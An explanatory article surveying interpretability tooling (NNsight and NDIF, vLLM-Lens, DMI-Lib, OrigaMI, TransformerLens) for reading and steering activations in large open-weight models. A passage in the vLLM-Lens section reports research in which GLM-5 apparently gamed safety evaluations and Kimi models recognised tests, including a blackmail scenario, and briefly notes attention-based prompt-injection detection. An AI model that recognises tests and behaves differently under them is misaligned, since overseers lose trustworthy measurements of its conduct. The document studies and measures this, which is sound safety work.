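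Goodfire says an advantage of steering over prompting is that it can control a model's reasoning, while prompting generally changes only the answers. It doesn't compare the two on Kimi, though asking for slang in a prompt would have been an easy test. Deng said on the podcast that steering in the company's first product had worked less well than prompting or fine-tuning. She also said that probes trained on raw activations had often detected harmful intent, hallucinations and similar problems better than probes trained on SAE features, though the SAE probes did better for one customer with noisy data. If she is right, the extraction software may turn out to be more useful than the SAE, since probes can be trained on the extracted activations without an SAE.

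### What Goodfire left out

All of this comes from Goodfire itself. The speed and storage figures are consistent with one another and with the model's dimensions, but the post shows only a few of the SAE's features and gives no measure of the dictionary's quality.

Such measures are routine. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), for example, trained SAEs on 500 million tokens from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For its main experiments, it kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance in activations from data they had not been trained on. Without a similar figure for Kimi, a reader can't tell whether the SAE captures most of what the layer computes or only a small set of easily recognised features, since a good slang feature could appear in either case.

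Goodfire also hasn't said which layer it read or what the work cost, and it hasn't published the modified engine or the SAE. It had been more open with DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Goodfire's *Under the hood of a reasoning model* announced the release of two SAEs for R1 and one of the datasets behind them. In June 2026, the company's public page listed six models, and the newest shown dated from August 2025, before Kimi K2 Thinking existed. Goodfire was still uploading activation datasets there, but they came from a robotics model. So outsiders could learn from the design, which the post explains well, but they had to write the code themselves and could not check the features.

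### Public alternatives and a larger Kimi

Some of that code now exists in public engines, partly because people also need activations for speculative decoding. This technique speeds up a large model by having a small one guess the next few tokens, and the small model guesses better if it trains on the large model's activations. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, by Schmitt-Ulms, describes a feature built to supply activations for this training. His team had previously modified vLLM heavily, as Goodfire did with SGLang, and found that each change to the engine meant more maintenance.

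vLLM's new extraction feature treats activations as the attention cache of a dummy model, so the engine's existing code reserves memory for them and keeps them matched to their tokens. The first version blocked the engine while writing to disk. By June 2026, vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* described writing in the background and saving each token's ID with its vector. Users still had to turn off the splitting of long prompts, and without splitting, very long documents are harder to process.

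SGLang's *Model Hooks* is a more basic option that attaches PyTorch hooks when the server starts, but the researcher still has to write the code to copy and match activations. More complete research tools have also appeared, with measured overheads, which Goodfire's account does not include.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Kimi K2.5*), four weeks before Goodfire published its post, and Kimi K3 in July. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and 93 layers, and uses 104 billion weights per token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). One Hugging Face user expected its weights to take about 98 GB on each of 16 H200s, or nearly 1.6 TB in total. Eight H200s have 1.1 TB of memory, so Goodfire's single-node setup would not work for K3 on that hardware.

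One configuration in NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* uses 32 H200s, with pipeline parallelism over four groups of eight. A cluster of 80 GPUs could hold two copies of the model in this configuration. If the cluster ran K3 as efficiently as Goodfire ran K2 Thinking, the same 3 billion tokens would take about a day and cost less than $5,000. The hooks would need more work than they did for K2 Thinking, since each layer would be in only one of the four groups.

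K3 also has attention residuals, which let a layer read the residual streams of earlier layers directly. In Kimi K2, information from a token's earlier layers reaches later layers at the same position only through the vector Goodfire saved. In K3, layer 60 can also read directly from layer 10, so a vector saved at layer 40 may lack information that later layers use, and a steering vector added there may have less effect.

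## NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B for free, but running it takes about 16 H100s. At $2.95 per H100 hour, the rental price used for Gemma Scope, that is $47 an hour, or about $34,000 a month. A researcher who is still exploring would waste most of that money, because a typical experiment takes seconds and the GPUs then sit idle while the researcher decides what to try next.

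Northeastern University runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large open-weight models loaded so that many researchers can take turns running experiments on them over the internet. Researchers write these experiments with NNsight, an open-source Python library from the same team. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built both because they thought academic research had fallen behind the models, and surveyed the literature to show this.

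### Which models researchers had studied

The NNsight team started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability research by Ferrando and colleagues. They removed papers that were published before 2019, had no experiments on models, or studied only closed models, custom models or networks other than transformers. For each of the remaining 184, they recorded the largest model studied and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%. A few models, mostly older BERT-type ones, had no published score, so the team estimated it from models of similar size.

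Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, and a small group used models that scored 70% or more. Llama 3.1 405B, the most capable open-weight model at the time, scores about 85%.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also found that in 2019 and 2020, the median open-weight language model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the surveyed papers. In 2024, it was 10.3 times as large. They call this a growing disparity, but the ratio ranged from 4.8 to 67.7 in the years between, so the trend is rough.

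Capable open models existed by 2023, but most researchers still used weaker ones. The team concludes that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason. This is plausible, but the survey recorded which models people used, not why. The 13-billion-parameter Llama, released in February 2023, scores about 47% on MMLU and takes up 26 GB, so a group that wanted to get past 40% needed one good GPU rather than several servers. Some groups probably lacked even that. Others had probably finished their experiments months before publication, wanted to compare their results with earlier work on GPT-2, or needed a model small enough to analyze completely.

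Infrastructure better explains why so few people studied the very largest models, which don't fit on one server. Even there, the sample is a limitation, because Ferrando and colleagues were reviewing methods, and people often introduce a method on a small model.

### One experiment, on a laptop and on a server

Activation patching is a common experiment in which a researcher copies an activation from one prompt into the model's run on another and checks whether the answer changes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with two landmarks. Llama 3.1 8B normally completes "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". When they replace one vector with the matching vector from a prompt about the Colosseum, it answers "Rome". In the current version of NNsight, the experiment looks roughly like this:

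```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B", dispatch=True)

with model.trace("The Colosseum is located in the city of"):
    vector = model.model.layers[5].output[0, -7].save()

with model.trace("The Louvre is located in the city of"):
    model.model.layers[5].output[0, -7] = vector
    answer = model.output.logits[0, -1].argmax().save()

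print(model.tokenizer.decode(answer))
```

The index -7 picks the seventh token from the end, which is the last token in the landmark's name. If changing that one vector changes the city, the vector must carry information about which landmark the prompt mentions.

To try the same thing on a model fifty times as large, the researcher changes the model's name, picks a layer at a similar depth and asks for remote execution:

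```python
model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-405B")

with model.session(remote=True):
    with model.trace("The Colosseum is located in the city of"):
        vector = model.model.layers[20].output[0, -7].save()
    with model.trace("The Louvre is located in the city of"):
        model.model.layers[20].output[0, -7] = vector
        answer = model.output.logits[0, -1].argmax().save()
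```

The laptop never downloads the weights. The session sends both passes as one request, so the server doesn't have to wait for the laptop between them. The researcher has to test whether layer 20 is the right place in the larger model.

### The intervention graph

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed the system around what they call an intervention graph, a description of an experiment that a computer can store, send and run later.

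When the researcher's code runs on the laptop, NNsight has only a skeleton of the model, with the shape of every part but no weights. A request for the output of layer 20 returns a placeholder. Anything the code then does to the placeholder, such as taking a slice or finding the largest value, adds an operation to the graph. No part of the model has run yet, but NNsight can test the operations on fake data with the right shapes, which catches mistakes such as patching in a vector of the wrong length.

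At the end of the block, NNsight converts the graph to JSON and sends it to NDIF. The server queues it for the right model and allows only approved operations. Users can't modify the weights directly, so one person's experiment can't alter the model for the next user.

The server then merges the graph into the model's computation. Connections called getters carry activations from the model into the graph, and setters carry the results back. The merged computation must not contain a loop. For example, a researcher can use layer 5's activations to change layer 20, but not the reverse in the same pass, because layer 5 has already run.

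For a model split across GPUs, such as Llama 3.1 405B, NDIF gathers each full activation, applies the researcher's operations, and splits the result across the GPUs again, much as FlexModel does.

As the model runs, the server deletes each value in the graph once no remaining operation uses it. It sends only values marked with `save()` back to the laptop. In the example, these are one token and one 33 KB vector, compared with about 45 MB for the residual stream of the Louvre prompt at every layer.

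The library has since moved away from this design. According to *nnsight*, NDIF's documentation for version 0.6.2, NNsight now captures the source code inside the block and runs it in a separate thread. When the code accesses an activation, the thread waits until the model has computed it and then receives the actual values. This makes ordinary Python such as loops and conditions easier to use, but the code fails if it doesn't access activations in the order the model computes them.

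The change also weakens the contrast with Garçon, because the argument that NDIF could be shared safely relied on the server receiving a graph instead of arbitrary code. If the server now receives source code, safety depends on how well it restricts what that code can do. NNsight's technical documentation from January 2026 includes a whitelist of Python modules for remote jobs, but a whitelist for a whole programming language is harder to get right than one for a few hundred mathematical operations.

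### How long a request takes

The team timed a patching experiment on a batch of 32 short prompts, first on their own four-H100 server and then through NDIF. The table's last column is calculated from the other four.

| Model | Loading, own server | Loading, NDIF | One run, own server | One run, NDIF | Runs before own server is faster overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.33 s | 1.00 s | 9 |
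| OPT 66B | 23.7 s | 0.4 s | 1.89 s | 2.74 s | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 1.99 s | 2.37 s | 114 |

NDIF saves the time needed to load a model but adds as much as a second of communication to each run. Trying one idea on Llama 3.1 70B takes 3 seconds instead of 46, but a researcher with thousands of prompts to run would finish sooner on a private server, if one were available.

These times exclude any wait for other users. In a separate test, the team simulated up to 100 people sending short requests to Llama 3.1 8B, and the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users. NDIF handled the requests one after another, though the team planned to combine them into shared batches. If 20 people sent the OPT 66B experiment at once, the last would wait about 40 seconds, which is less than many university clusters take to start a job.

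The team also compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at patching because Petals has to send activations to the user's computer and back for every change.

Other tools are faster for bulk jobs. NNsight can also run on top of vLLM, and this has worked with tensor parallelism since December 2025 (NDIF, *Releases*, 2026). However, *vLLM-Lens* reports that its own tool was about ten times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version on one task.

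### Hardware, models and users

NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. According to *Cracking open AI's black box*, NDIF's home page in June 2026, it uses one node with eight H200 GPUs and six nodes that each have four A40s, an older and smaller GPU. NCSA's *Delta* lists eight such H200 nodes and 100 A40 nodes in total, so NDIF has a modest share of one academic machine.

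In June the home page showed four models. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 were "warm", which presumably means the server loads them when somebody asks. The H200 node has 1,128 GB of memory. Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB, and R1, at one byte per weight, takes about 671 GB, so the node can hold either but not both. Two researchers who want different large models have to take turns, and each switch means loading hundreds of gigabytes. Users can also ask for other models, including checkpoints saved partway through training, and the selection in April included an image generator (NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*).

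The hardware also limits model size. Kimi K3, at nearly 1.6 TB, would not fit on the H200 node. The Llama models date from July 2024 and R1 from January 2025, so by late 2026 people using these four models were again studying systems well behind the best open-weight models. The four were still far larger than most models in the survey.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the project with a $9 million award, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. Goodfire raised more than 16 times as much in a single round. NDIF is free, but only for research and teaching by people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. People in any country can use NNsight on their own hardware. Those who don't want to write code can use Workbench, a browser tool.

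By June 2026 NDIF counted more than 110 papers that used NDIF or NNsight and over 1,200 members in its online chat group. The paper count is limited evidence that the bottleneck has eased, because it combines the library with the service and would include a paper that used NNsight on a small model run locally. A count of papers on Llama 3.1 405B or R1 by groups without large servers would be much better evidence of whether researchers who were shut out have started to publish.

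NDIF suits experiments that return small results, but it is a poor way to collect training data for a feature dictionary. The 33 TB that Goodfire saved from Kimi K2 Thinking would take more than six days to download over the 60 MB per second network in the Petals test. Training on the server avoids the download, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues print sample code that trains a probe on Llama 3.1 405B. However, the sample gives the probe inputs of length 4,096, the width of the 8B model, so it can't have run as printed. They report no timings for remote training.

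### TransformerLens and nnterp

NNsight runs a model's original code, usually from Hugging Face's Transformers library, where most open-weight models appear. Each model family names its parts differently in that code. Layers are at `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama, so an experiment written for one won't run on the other without edits.

TransformerLens used to rewrite every architecture in one common form so that an experiment would work on any supported model. It also simplified the weights as it loaded them, for example by merging the scaling factors of one step into the next matrix. This made some analyses easier, but it probably also explains why TransformerLens was by far the slowest to load of the four libraries that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed.

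A rewritten model can also differ from the original. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the output scores of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, typically differ by about 0.002 at half precision. The difference is small, but tiny errors can send a token to a different expert, and the two versions then apply different weights to it.

The bigger problem was that somebody had to reprogram each new architecture by hand, so support "lagged behind the field" (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). Version 3.0, released in April 2026, instead wraps the Hugging Face model in an adapter that maps each part to a common name. It supports 48 architectures, up from about two dozen families, and leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks for the old simplifications. For work on large models, however, the release was at least temporarily a step backwards, because it launched without the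 old option for spreading a model over several GPUs. TransformerLens' migration guide says the right approach is still being worked out.

The smaller, earlier project *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a thin layer on top of NNsight. It keeps each model's original code but gives the parts common names, so `layers_output[5]` works on GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. It also tests each model on loading, for example by checking that changing an activation affects the output.

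These tests matter because the original code can change without warning. In version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Llama and Qwen began to return their activations directly instead of as the first item in a list. Old experiment code that read item 0 then got only the first prompt's activations, often with no error message. According to Dumas, nnterp's tests caught this on the first day, but he warns that they are only sanity checks.

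| | NNsight | nnterp | TransformerLens 1 and 2 | TransformerLens 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | Original | Original | Rewritten | Original |
| Names of parts | Differ by family | Common | Common | Common |
| To add an architecture | Usually nothing | Map the names | Rewrite the model | Write an adapter |
| Several GPUs | Yes | Yes, through NNsight | Yes | Not at release |

The common names do not cover every part of a model. In 2025 nnterp had no standard names for the inner values of the MLP, and reading attention patterns required a slower version of the attention code. Users can access anything missing through plain NNsight. Dumas was still exploring how to run nnterp's experiments on NDIF, so researchers who wanted to work with the largest models had to use NNsight's own names.

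### Offering the same interface on a closed model

NDIF's free GPU time helps only with models whose weights are already public, so it does nothing for someone who wants to look inside Claude or GPT. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that OpenAI had reasoning models before DeepSeek did, but research on the internals of reasoning models concentrated on DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave outsiders no access. Better infrastructure for open models would not have changed that.

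Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a key limitation, but argue that any model owner could offer the same interface, since researchers send their code to the model and the weights stay where they are. Bau and colleagues develop the idea into a policy proposal in which a company would run outsiders' experiments inside its own secure system, monitor their activity and limit how much they could download. Bau directs NDIF, and his co-authors include founders of two organisations that sell or carry out this kind of analysis, so he and those founders would benefit if companies agreed.

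Protecting a model's weights from theft would depend largely on the limit on downloads. NNsight lets a researcher pass any vectors through any part of a model. For a simple matrix layer, passing in the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) returns the layer's weights. An owner could block that request, but someone who collects enough of the layer's ordinary inputs and outputs can also solve for the weights. Either way, the thief has to download about as much data as the weights contain. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that is 810 GB, which would take more than two years at 1 GB a day.

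A limit of 1 GB a day would still allow a lot of research. The landmark experiment returns 33 KB, and 1 GB holds about 30,000 vectors of that size, enough to train many probes. The limit would rule out downloading the activations needed to train a feature dictionary, so an outside team that wanted its own dictionary of a closed model would have to train it on the owner's GPUs.

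## vLLM-Lens and DMI-Lib: reading activations inside fast inference engines

NDIF works well for short experiments, but less well for testing a probe on hundreds of conversations with a trillion-parameter model or checking every answer a public chatbot gives. These jobs need the speed of an inference engine like vLLM, but ordinary hooks greatly slow such engines.

Two public tools from 2026 try to keep it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangers, built vLLM-Lens for research on the largest open-weight models. DMI-Lib, from the University of Maryland, reads activations continuously while a model serves users.

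### Finding one request in a shared batch

Auditors of open-weight models often generated conversations with vLLM, then loaded the same model in Hugging Face's Transformers library to read its activations. With *vLLM-Lens*, they can do both in one run. Each request can include extra settings that specify which layers' activations to save or supply a steering vector.

The plug-in then has to find that request's tokens in the shared batch, the same problem Goodfire had in SGLang. For each pass, vLLM keeps a list of the requests and a list of the rows where each one starts. Suppose request A is a new 500-token prompt, while B and C are each writing their next token. In outline, the hook does this:

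```python
starts = [0, 500, 501, 502]
for i, request in enumerate(["A", "B", "C"]):
    rows = slice(starts[i], starts[i + 1])
    if request in steering:
        hidden[rows] += steering[request]
    if request in wanted and gpu == 0:
        save(request, hidden[rows])
```

A researcher can therefore record A, steer B and leave C alone in the same pass.

The last condition limits saving to one GPU, since all the GPUs hold the same residual stream after an all-reduce. Steering has to happen on every GPU because each uses its own copy to compute its share of the next layer. If only one of four GPUs added the steering vector, a quarter of the next layer's work would use the changed activation and the rest would use the original, and the next all-reduce would sum these incompatible results.

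vLLM-Lens compresses the saved rows without loss and keeps them in CPU memory until the request ends. vLLM sometimes runs a few tokens past the end of an answer, so the plug-in also trims the surplus vectors.

The same batch can include requests to an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about an activation that a researcher inserts into it. The oracle can be a small add-on to the weights of the model under study. vLLM applies the add-on only to the requests that specify it, so the researcher doesn't have to load a trillion-weight model twice.

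### How fast vLLM-Lens is

The single-GPU speed test used OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2022. The model generated 1,000 answers to prompts from the Alpaca dataset while each tool saved one layer's residual stream for every token.

| Tool | Time, with vLLM-Lens as 1 |
|---|---|
| Plain vLLM, saving nothing | about 0.8 |
| vLLM-Lens | 1 |
| Transformers | 8.1 |
| NNsight's vLLM version (0.6.3) | 10.6 |
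| TransformerLens | 44.8 |

Most of vLLM-Lens's speed advantage over Transformers comes from vLLM itself. By these figures, plain vLLM was about ten times as fast as Transformers, and vLLM-Lens was roughly a fifth slower than plain vLLM. It attaches PyTorch hooks and so runs without CUDA graphs, which probably accounts for some of the slowdown.

The developers had tuned vLLM-Lens on the cluster they used for the test, and they warn that this may favour it. They attribute most of NNsight's slowness to a fault that its maintainers were already fixing. In a provisional test of the fix, NNsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four, so vLLM-Lens's tenfold lead was probably temporary. But the developers expect vLLM-Lens to have a bigger advantage in real audits, where different requests in a batch need different treatment.

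For larger models, they ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing conversations, using nodes with four H100s each. The last column again uses a rental price of $2.95 per H100 hour.

| Model | Weights | Nodes | GPUs | Time (min:s) | GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 1 | 2 | 1:58 | $0.19 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 billion | 1 | 4 | 1:56 | $0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 4 | 16 | 3:22 | $2.65 |
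| GLM-5 (one byte per weight) | 745 billion | 5 | 20 | 5:43 | $5.62 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4 | 16 | 4:26 | $3.49 |

A white-box test of a trillion-parameter model took under five minutes and cost no more than a few dollars. As with Llama 3.1 405B, the main expense is keeping 16 GPUs reserved between experiments.

The table shows that the tool works at this scale, but not how much the hooks slow these models down, because the developers give no times without them. There is also no comparison with NNsight's vLLM version, which had no pipeline parallelism and ran out of memory even on small models with more than about 100 samples.

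vLLM-Lens reads and changes only the residual stream. Anyone who wants a different hook has to edit the source code, though the developers say coding agents manage this fairly easily.

### Whether researchers need models this large

The developers cite research on evaluation gaming by their AISI colleagues Read et al. (2026) as a reason for building the tool. In evaluation gaming, a model behaves better because it suspects it is being tested. Read et al. put open-weight models into situations that tempt them to misbehave, including a scenario from Anthropic in which the model can blackmail someone.

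GLM-5 showed signs of gaming the tests. Kimi K2.5 showed evaluation awareness without gaming. It mentioned a possible test in about 25% of its blackmail runs, but it was about as likely to blackmail in those runs as in the others. Read and colleagues didn't find these phenomena in smaller models.

This is good evidence that some questions about behaviour require very large models, but weaker evidence that they require hooks, because a researcher can make this comparison from the models' written reasoning and actions alone. The AISI team did need hooks for a follow-up, in which it used steering vectors to suppress GLM-5's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic had done with its own models. If smaller models don't game tests, researchers can't use them to find out whether such steering stops the gaming. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists some of this team's work among the safety research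 that needs access to weights.

Smaller models also seem to represent the difference between a test and ordinary use, even if this doesn't change what they do in the blackmail scenario. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six open-weight models, including Olmo 3, whose largest version has 32 billion weights. A probe built from simple pairs of contrasting prompts worked on benchmarks that were not used to build it, and the researchers could also steer the models with it.

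Results also change quickly with the model and the scenario. In a scenario about a funding email, Kimi K2.5 mentioned a test in only about 7% of runs. Read and colleagues found the gaming in GLM but not in Kimi. Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, later tested the next versions of both models and scored Kimi K2.6 at 60% for recognising a test and adjusting to it, against 39% for GLM 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Either the new versions differ from the old ones or the two teams' tests measure different things, and finding out which requires running large models again.

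### Hooks inside the CUDA graph

A researcher can easily accept a job that takes a quarter longer, but a company serving a model to the public would need a quarter more GPUs to make up for the slowdown. Yu and colleagues therefore designed DMI-Lib to keep the CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of operations that a GPU can replay without running any Python.

Their hook looks like an ordinary PyTorch module, and a developer can insert it at almost any point in a model with two lines of code. When the model reaches it, the hook launches a GPU operation that copies the activation into a buffer in GPU memory. The engine records this operation along with the model's other GPU operations, so every replay repeats the copy.

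Since a recorded operation can't call Python code, DMI-Lib keeps in memory the choices of what to save and where to save it, and the copying operation looks them up each time it runs. For example, the operation reads the next free position in a ring buffer, writes the activation there and advances the position. To ignore certain requests, the CPU changes a list of the requests to keep, without changing the recording.

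A CPU thread empties the ring while the model keeps running, much as in Goodfire's pipeline. Because the hooks that will run and the requests in the batch are known before each pass, the CPU queues the labels ahead of time and matches them with the activations when they arrive.

Yu and colleagues measured how much recording activations slows inference on Qwen3-1.7B. With hooks in the graph, prefill took 1.4% longer and decode 5.1% longer. With the same hooks as Python callbacks, prefill took 21.6% longer and decode 63.7% longer, and nearly all of that delay came from slowing the model's own computation, not from moving data. This slowdown is probably greatest for small models, because their GPU operations are short.

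To test offline use, the team ran 500 requests from chatbot conversations through three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on one H100, using the Transformers library as the engine.

| Extra time compared with Transformers alone | DMI-Lib | NNsight | PyTorch hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hook per layer, plus two at the end | 1.0–3.3% | 21.4–57.2% | — |
| Seven hooks per layer | 0.4–6.8% | 54.1–71.2% | 34.0–59.8% |

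To test online use, the team sent requests to vLLM at random intervals and saved every layer's residual stream. The average overhead was about 6% at moderate load. With Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, each new token took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 7.0.

In these tests, DMI-Lib wrote its data to a database held in memory. In a separate run, writing to a database on disk added 4.9% to the time. The largest model had 14 billion weights, and the largest set-up used four GPUs with tensor parallelism and had at most 3.3% overhead. The design should extend to bigger clusters, because each GPU labels and saves its own pieces of an activation and another program joins them later. But Yu and colleagues report no test on a model that needs several nodes.

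DMI-Lib copies activations without changing them, so it can't steer. An operator could still use what it reads to stop an answer halfway through.

### The limit set by the GPU-to-CPU link

Every activation that leaves a GPU for storage crosses the link to the CPU. On an H100, this link carries at most about 64 GB per second in each direction, roughly a fiftieth of the bandwidth of the GPU's own memory. Better hook software can use the link more efficiently but can't raise this limit.

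How soon the link fills up depends on what the hooks copy, and attention patterns fill it soonest. An attention block contains several parallel heads. For every token, each head computes weights for that token and all earlier ones, and each token's weights add up to 1. The table of weights is the head's attention pattern, and it shows which tokens the head takes information from. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total.

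The table below assumes one H100 processes prompts with this model at 25,000 tokens per second, about 40% of the GPU's rated speed.

| What the hooks copy | Per token | Per second |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | 8 KB | 0.2 GB |
| Residual stream, all layers | 0.26 MB | 6.6 GB |
| Inner MLP values, all layers | 0.92 MB | 23 GB |
| Attention patterns, 2,000-token prompts | 4.1 MB | 102 GB |
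| Attention patterns, 8,000-token prompts | 16.4 MB | 410 GB |

The link can carry everything down to the inner MLP values. Attention patterns exceed its capacity even for fairly short prompts, and the excess grows with prompt length because each token has a weight for every token before it.

Yu and colleagues deliberately overloaded DMI-Lib with a prefill-only test, because prefill produces activations fastest. A small set of hooks added 13% to 32% to the running time. With all 325 hooks on, including those for attention patterns, the overhead was 575% to 726%, so a one-minute job took seven or eight minutes. Ordinary PyTorch hooks were only slightly worse, at 807%. A larger ring only postponed the slowdown, because activations still entered it faster than they left.

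Copying less data reduces the overhead. In one overloaded run, it fell from 692% to 56% when DMI-Lib stopped recording some of the requests. Users can also turn off hooks they don't need.

The link should matter less for larger models, at least for the residual stream, because computation grows faster with model size than activations do. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 405B would produce about 2 GB of residual stream per second per GPU if the GPUs shared the copying, compared with 6.6 GB for the 8B model.

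Storage fills up sooner. If Llama 3.1 8B served 16 requests a second, each with 760 tokens of prompt and answer (the average in one of the team's datasets), saving the residual stream at every layer would take about 275 TB a day. Few operators would keep that much data, and most wouldn't need to, because a probe reduces each vector to a single number.

Running the probe on the GPU is therefore more efficient. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes a system from the Technion in Israel that does this inside vLLM's CUDA graphs and typically sends out only a few bytes per request. Throughput fell by an average of 1.8% in tests of nine methods, including probes and several kinds of steering, on models with up to 123 billion weights.

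Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) added much more overhead. An SAE on one layer increased the time between tokens by 3% to 9%, and SAEs on five layers increased it by 14% to 43%. On Llama 3.1 70B, five SAEs also occupied 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs, memory that the engine would otherwise use to serve more requests. OrigaMI can return this memory to the engine while the SAEs are switched off. For a monitor that is always on, though, a probe adds far less overhead.

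### Why NNsight's results differ so much

NNsight looks hopeless in one of these comparisons and merely slow in another. Blum and colleagues add a result in between.

| | vLLM-Lens test | DMI-Lib test | OrigaMI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | vLLM-Lens | Transformers alone | vLLM alone |
| Model | OPT-30B | 4 to 14 billion weights | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Task | Save one layer | Save every layer | Steer one layer |
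| Measure | Time for the whole job | Time for the whole job | Gap between tokens |
| Extra time with NNsight | 960% | 21–71% | 154% |

The baseline probably explains most of the difference. Transformers is around ten times slower than vLLM, so a tool that adds 50% to Transformers' running time would take about 15 times as long as plain vLLM. The figure for the DMI-Lib test may be lower, since Yu and colleagues seem to have used a compiled version of Transformers, which is faster.

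The papers also tested different versions of NNsight. vLLM-Lens tested the faulty vLLM version, while DMI-Lib's offline test used Transformers as the engine. The choice of measure matters too, because the time between tokens doesn't show how many requests a tool can handle at once. A tool that uses more memory has to work in smaller batches, which lengthens the whole job even if each token arrives promptly.

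All three results come from people who built a competing tool. Timing each tool against plain vLLM on the intended model would be a better guide to choosing between them than any of these percentages.

### Why fast engines hide attention patterns

A hook in a fast inference engine couldn't copy attention patterns even with unlimited bandwidth, because the engine never holds them in a form the hook could copy.

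A simple attention program computes the whole table of weights, writes it to the GPU's main memory and reads it back to calculate the attention output. For an 8,000-token prompt, each layer of Llama 3.1 8B would need about 4 GB for its tables. vLLM and SGLang normally use some form of FlashAttention, which avoids writing these tables to main memory. It processes the earlier tokens in blocks small enough for the fast memory on the chip, adds each block's contribution to the output and discards the block's scores.

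The attention weight on a token is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all tokens. FlashAttention finishes computing this sum only at the last block, and by then it has discarded the scores from the earlier blocks, so the finished weights never exist on the GPU.

Blum and colleagues modified FlashAttention to keep the large weights. Here is how it works for one token that looks back at four others, one at a time, when the researcher wants every weight of at least 0.2:

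| Earlier token | e^score | Sum so far | Share of the sum so far | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 12 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The program keeps a score if its share of the sum so far is at least 0.2, so it keeps tokens 1, 3 and 4. Dropping token 2 is safe because its share can only shrink as the sum grows. At the end, the program calculates the final weights and drops token 3.

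Since the weights add up to 1, no more than five can reach 0.2, however long the prompt is. With 16,000-token prompts, this version reduced throughput by 5%, compared with 20% for recomputing the scores separately. But if a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, each weight is 0.001 and none appears in the results.

IBM's vLLM Hook takes another approach. In the DMI-Lib team's tests, its first version, from March 2026, took 10 to 15 times as long as plain vLLM to produce the first token of an answer, even at one request per second. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a rewrite from November that keeps CUDA graphs by default. They say it adds only a small overhead in decode but give no figure.

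vLLM Hook saves queries and keys, the vectors from which a head calculates its scores, and recomputes the attention of a few chosen heads afterwards. One use is to detect prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source tries to override a model's instructions. The example for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B lists 41 heads and saves the query of only the last token. If those heads pay unusually little attention to the original instructions, the prompt is suspect. The data then grow in proportion to the length of the prompt instead of its square.

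Someone first has to discover which 41 heads matter. Ko and colleagues leave this step outside their project and treat it as one that doesn't need vLLM. Their tool makes it efficient to use a known result about attention, but a researcher looking for a new one may still have to search with slower software.

### What the engines support on their own

vLLM's own feature for extracting activations started out with tight limits. In version 0.17, Yu and colleagues found that it worked only in prefill and only as part of speculative decoding. IBM's project page for its first version, IBM's *vLLM.hook*, adds that the built-in method has to load a draft model, which leaves less memory for the engine's cache.

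Ko and colleagues still wrote in November that vLLM doesn't let users read or change important internal states. That overstates the limits on reading, but they are probably right that most steering methods need a plug-in. In principle, users could also steer with SGLang's built-in hooks, but only with CUDA graphs turned off.

The residual stream is the only place that nearly every fast tool can read. It has the same width at every layer, and the engine already writes it to memory. Yu and colleagues found that copying the residual stream or MLP values left the model's output bit-for-bit identical. Copying queries and keys at the usual two-byte precision changed the output slightly, because the hooks stopped the compiler from merging neighbouring operations.

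This makes probes and steering the easiest methods to use on a very large model. A researcher studying how Kimi K2.5 moves information between tokens gets much less help, because vLLM-Lens does not provide attention patterns, and neither DMI-Lib nor OrigaMI has results for a model of that size.

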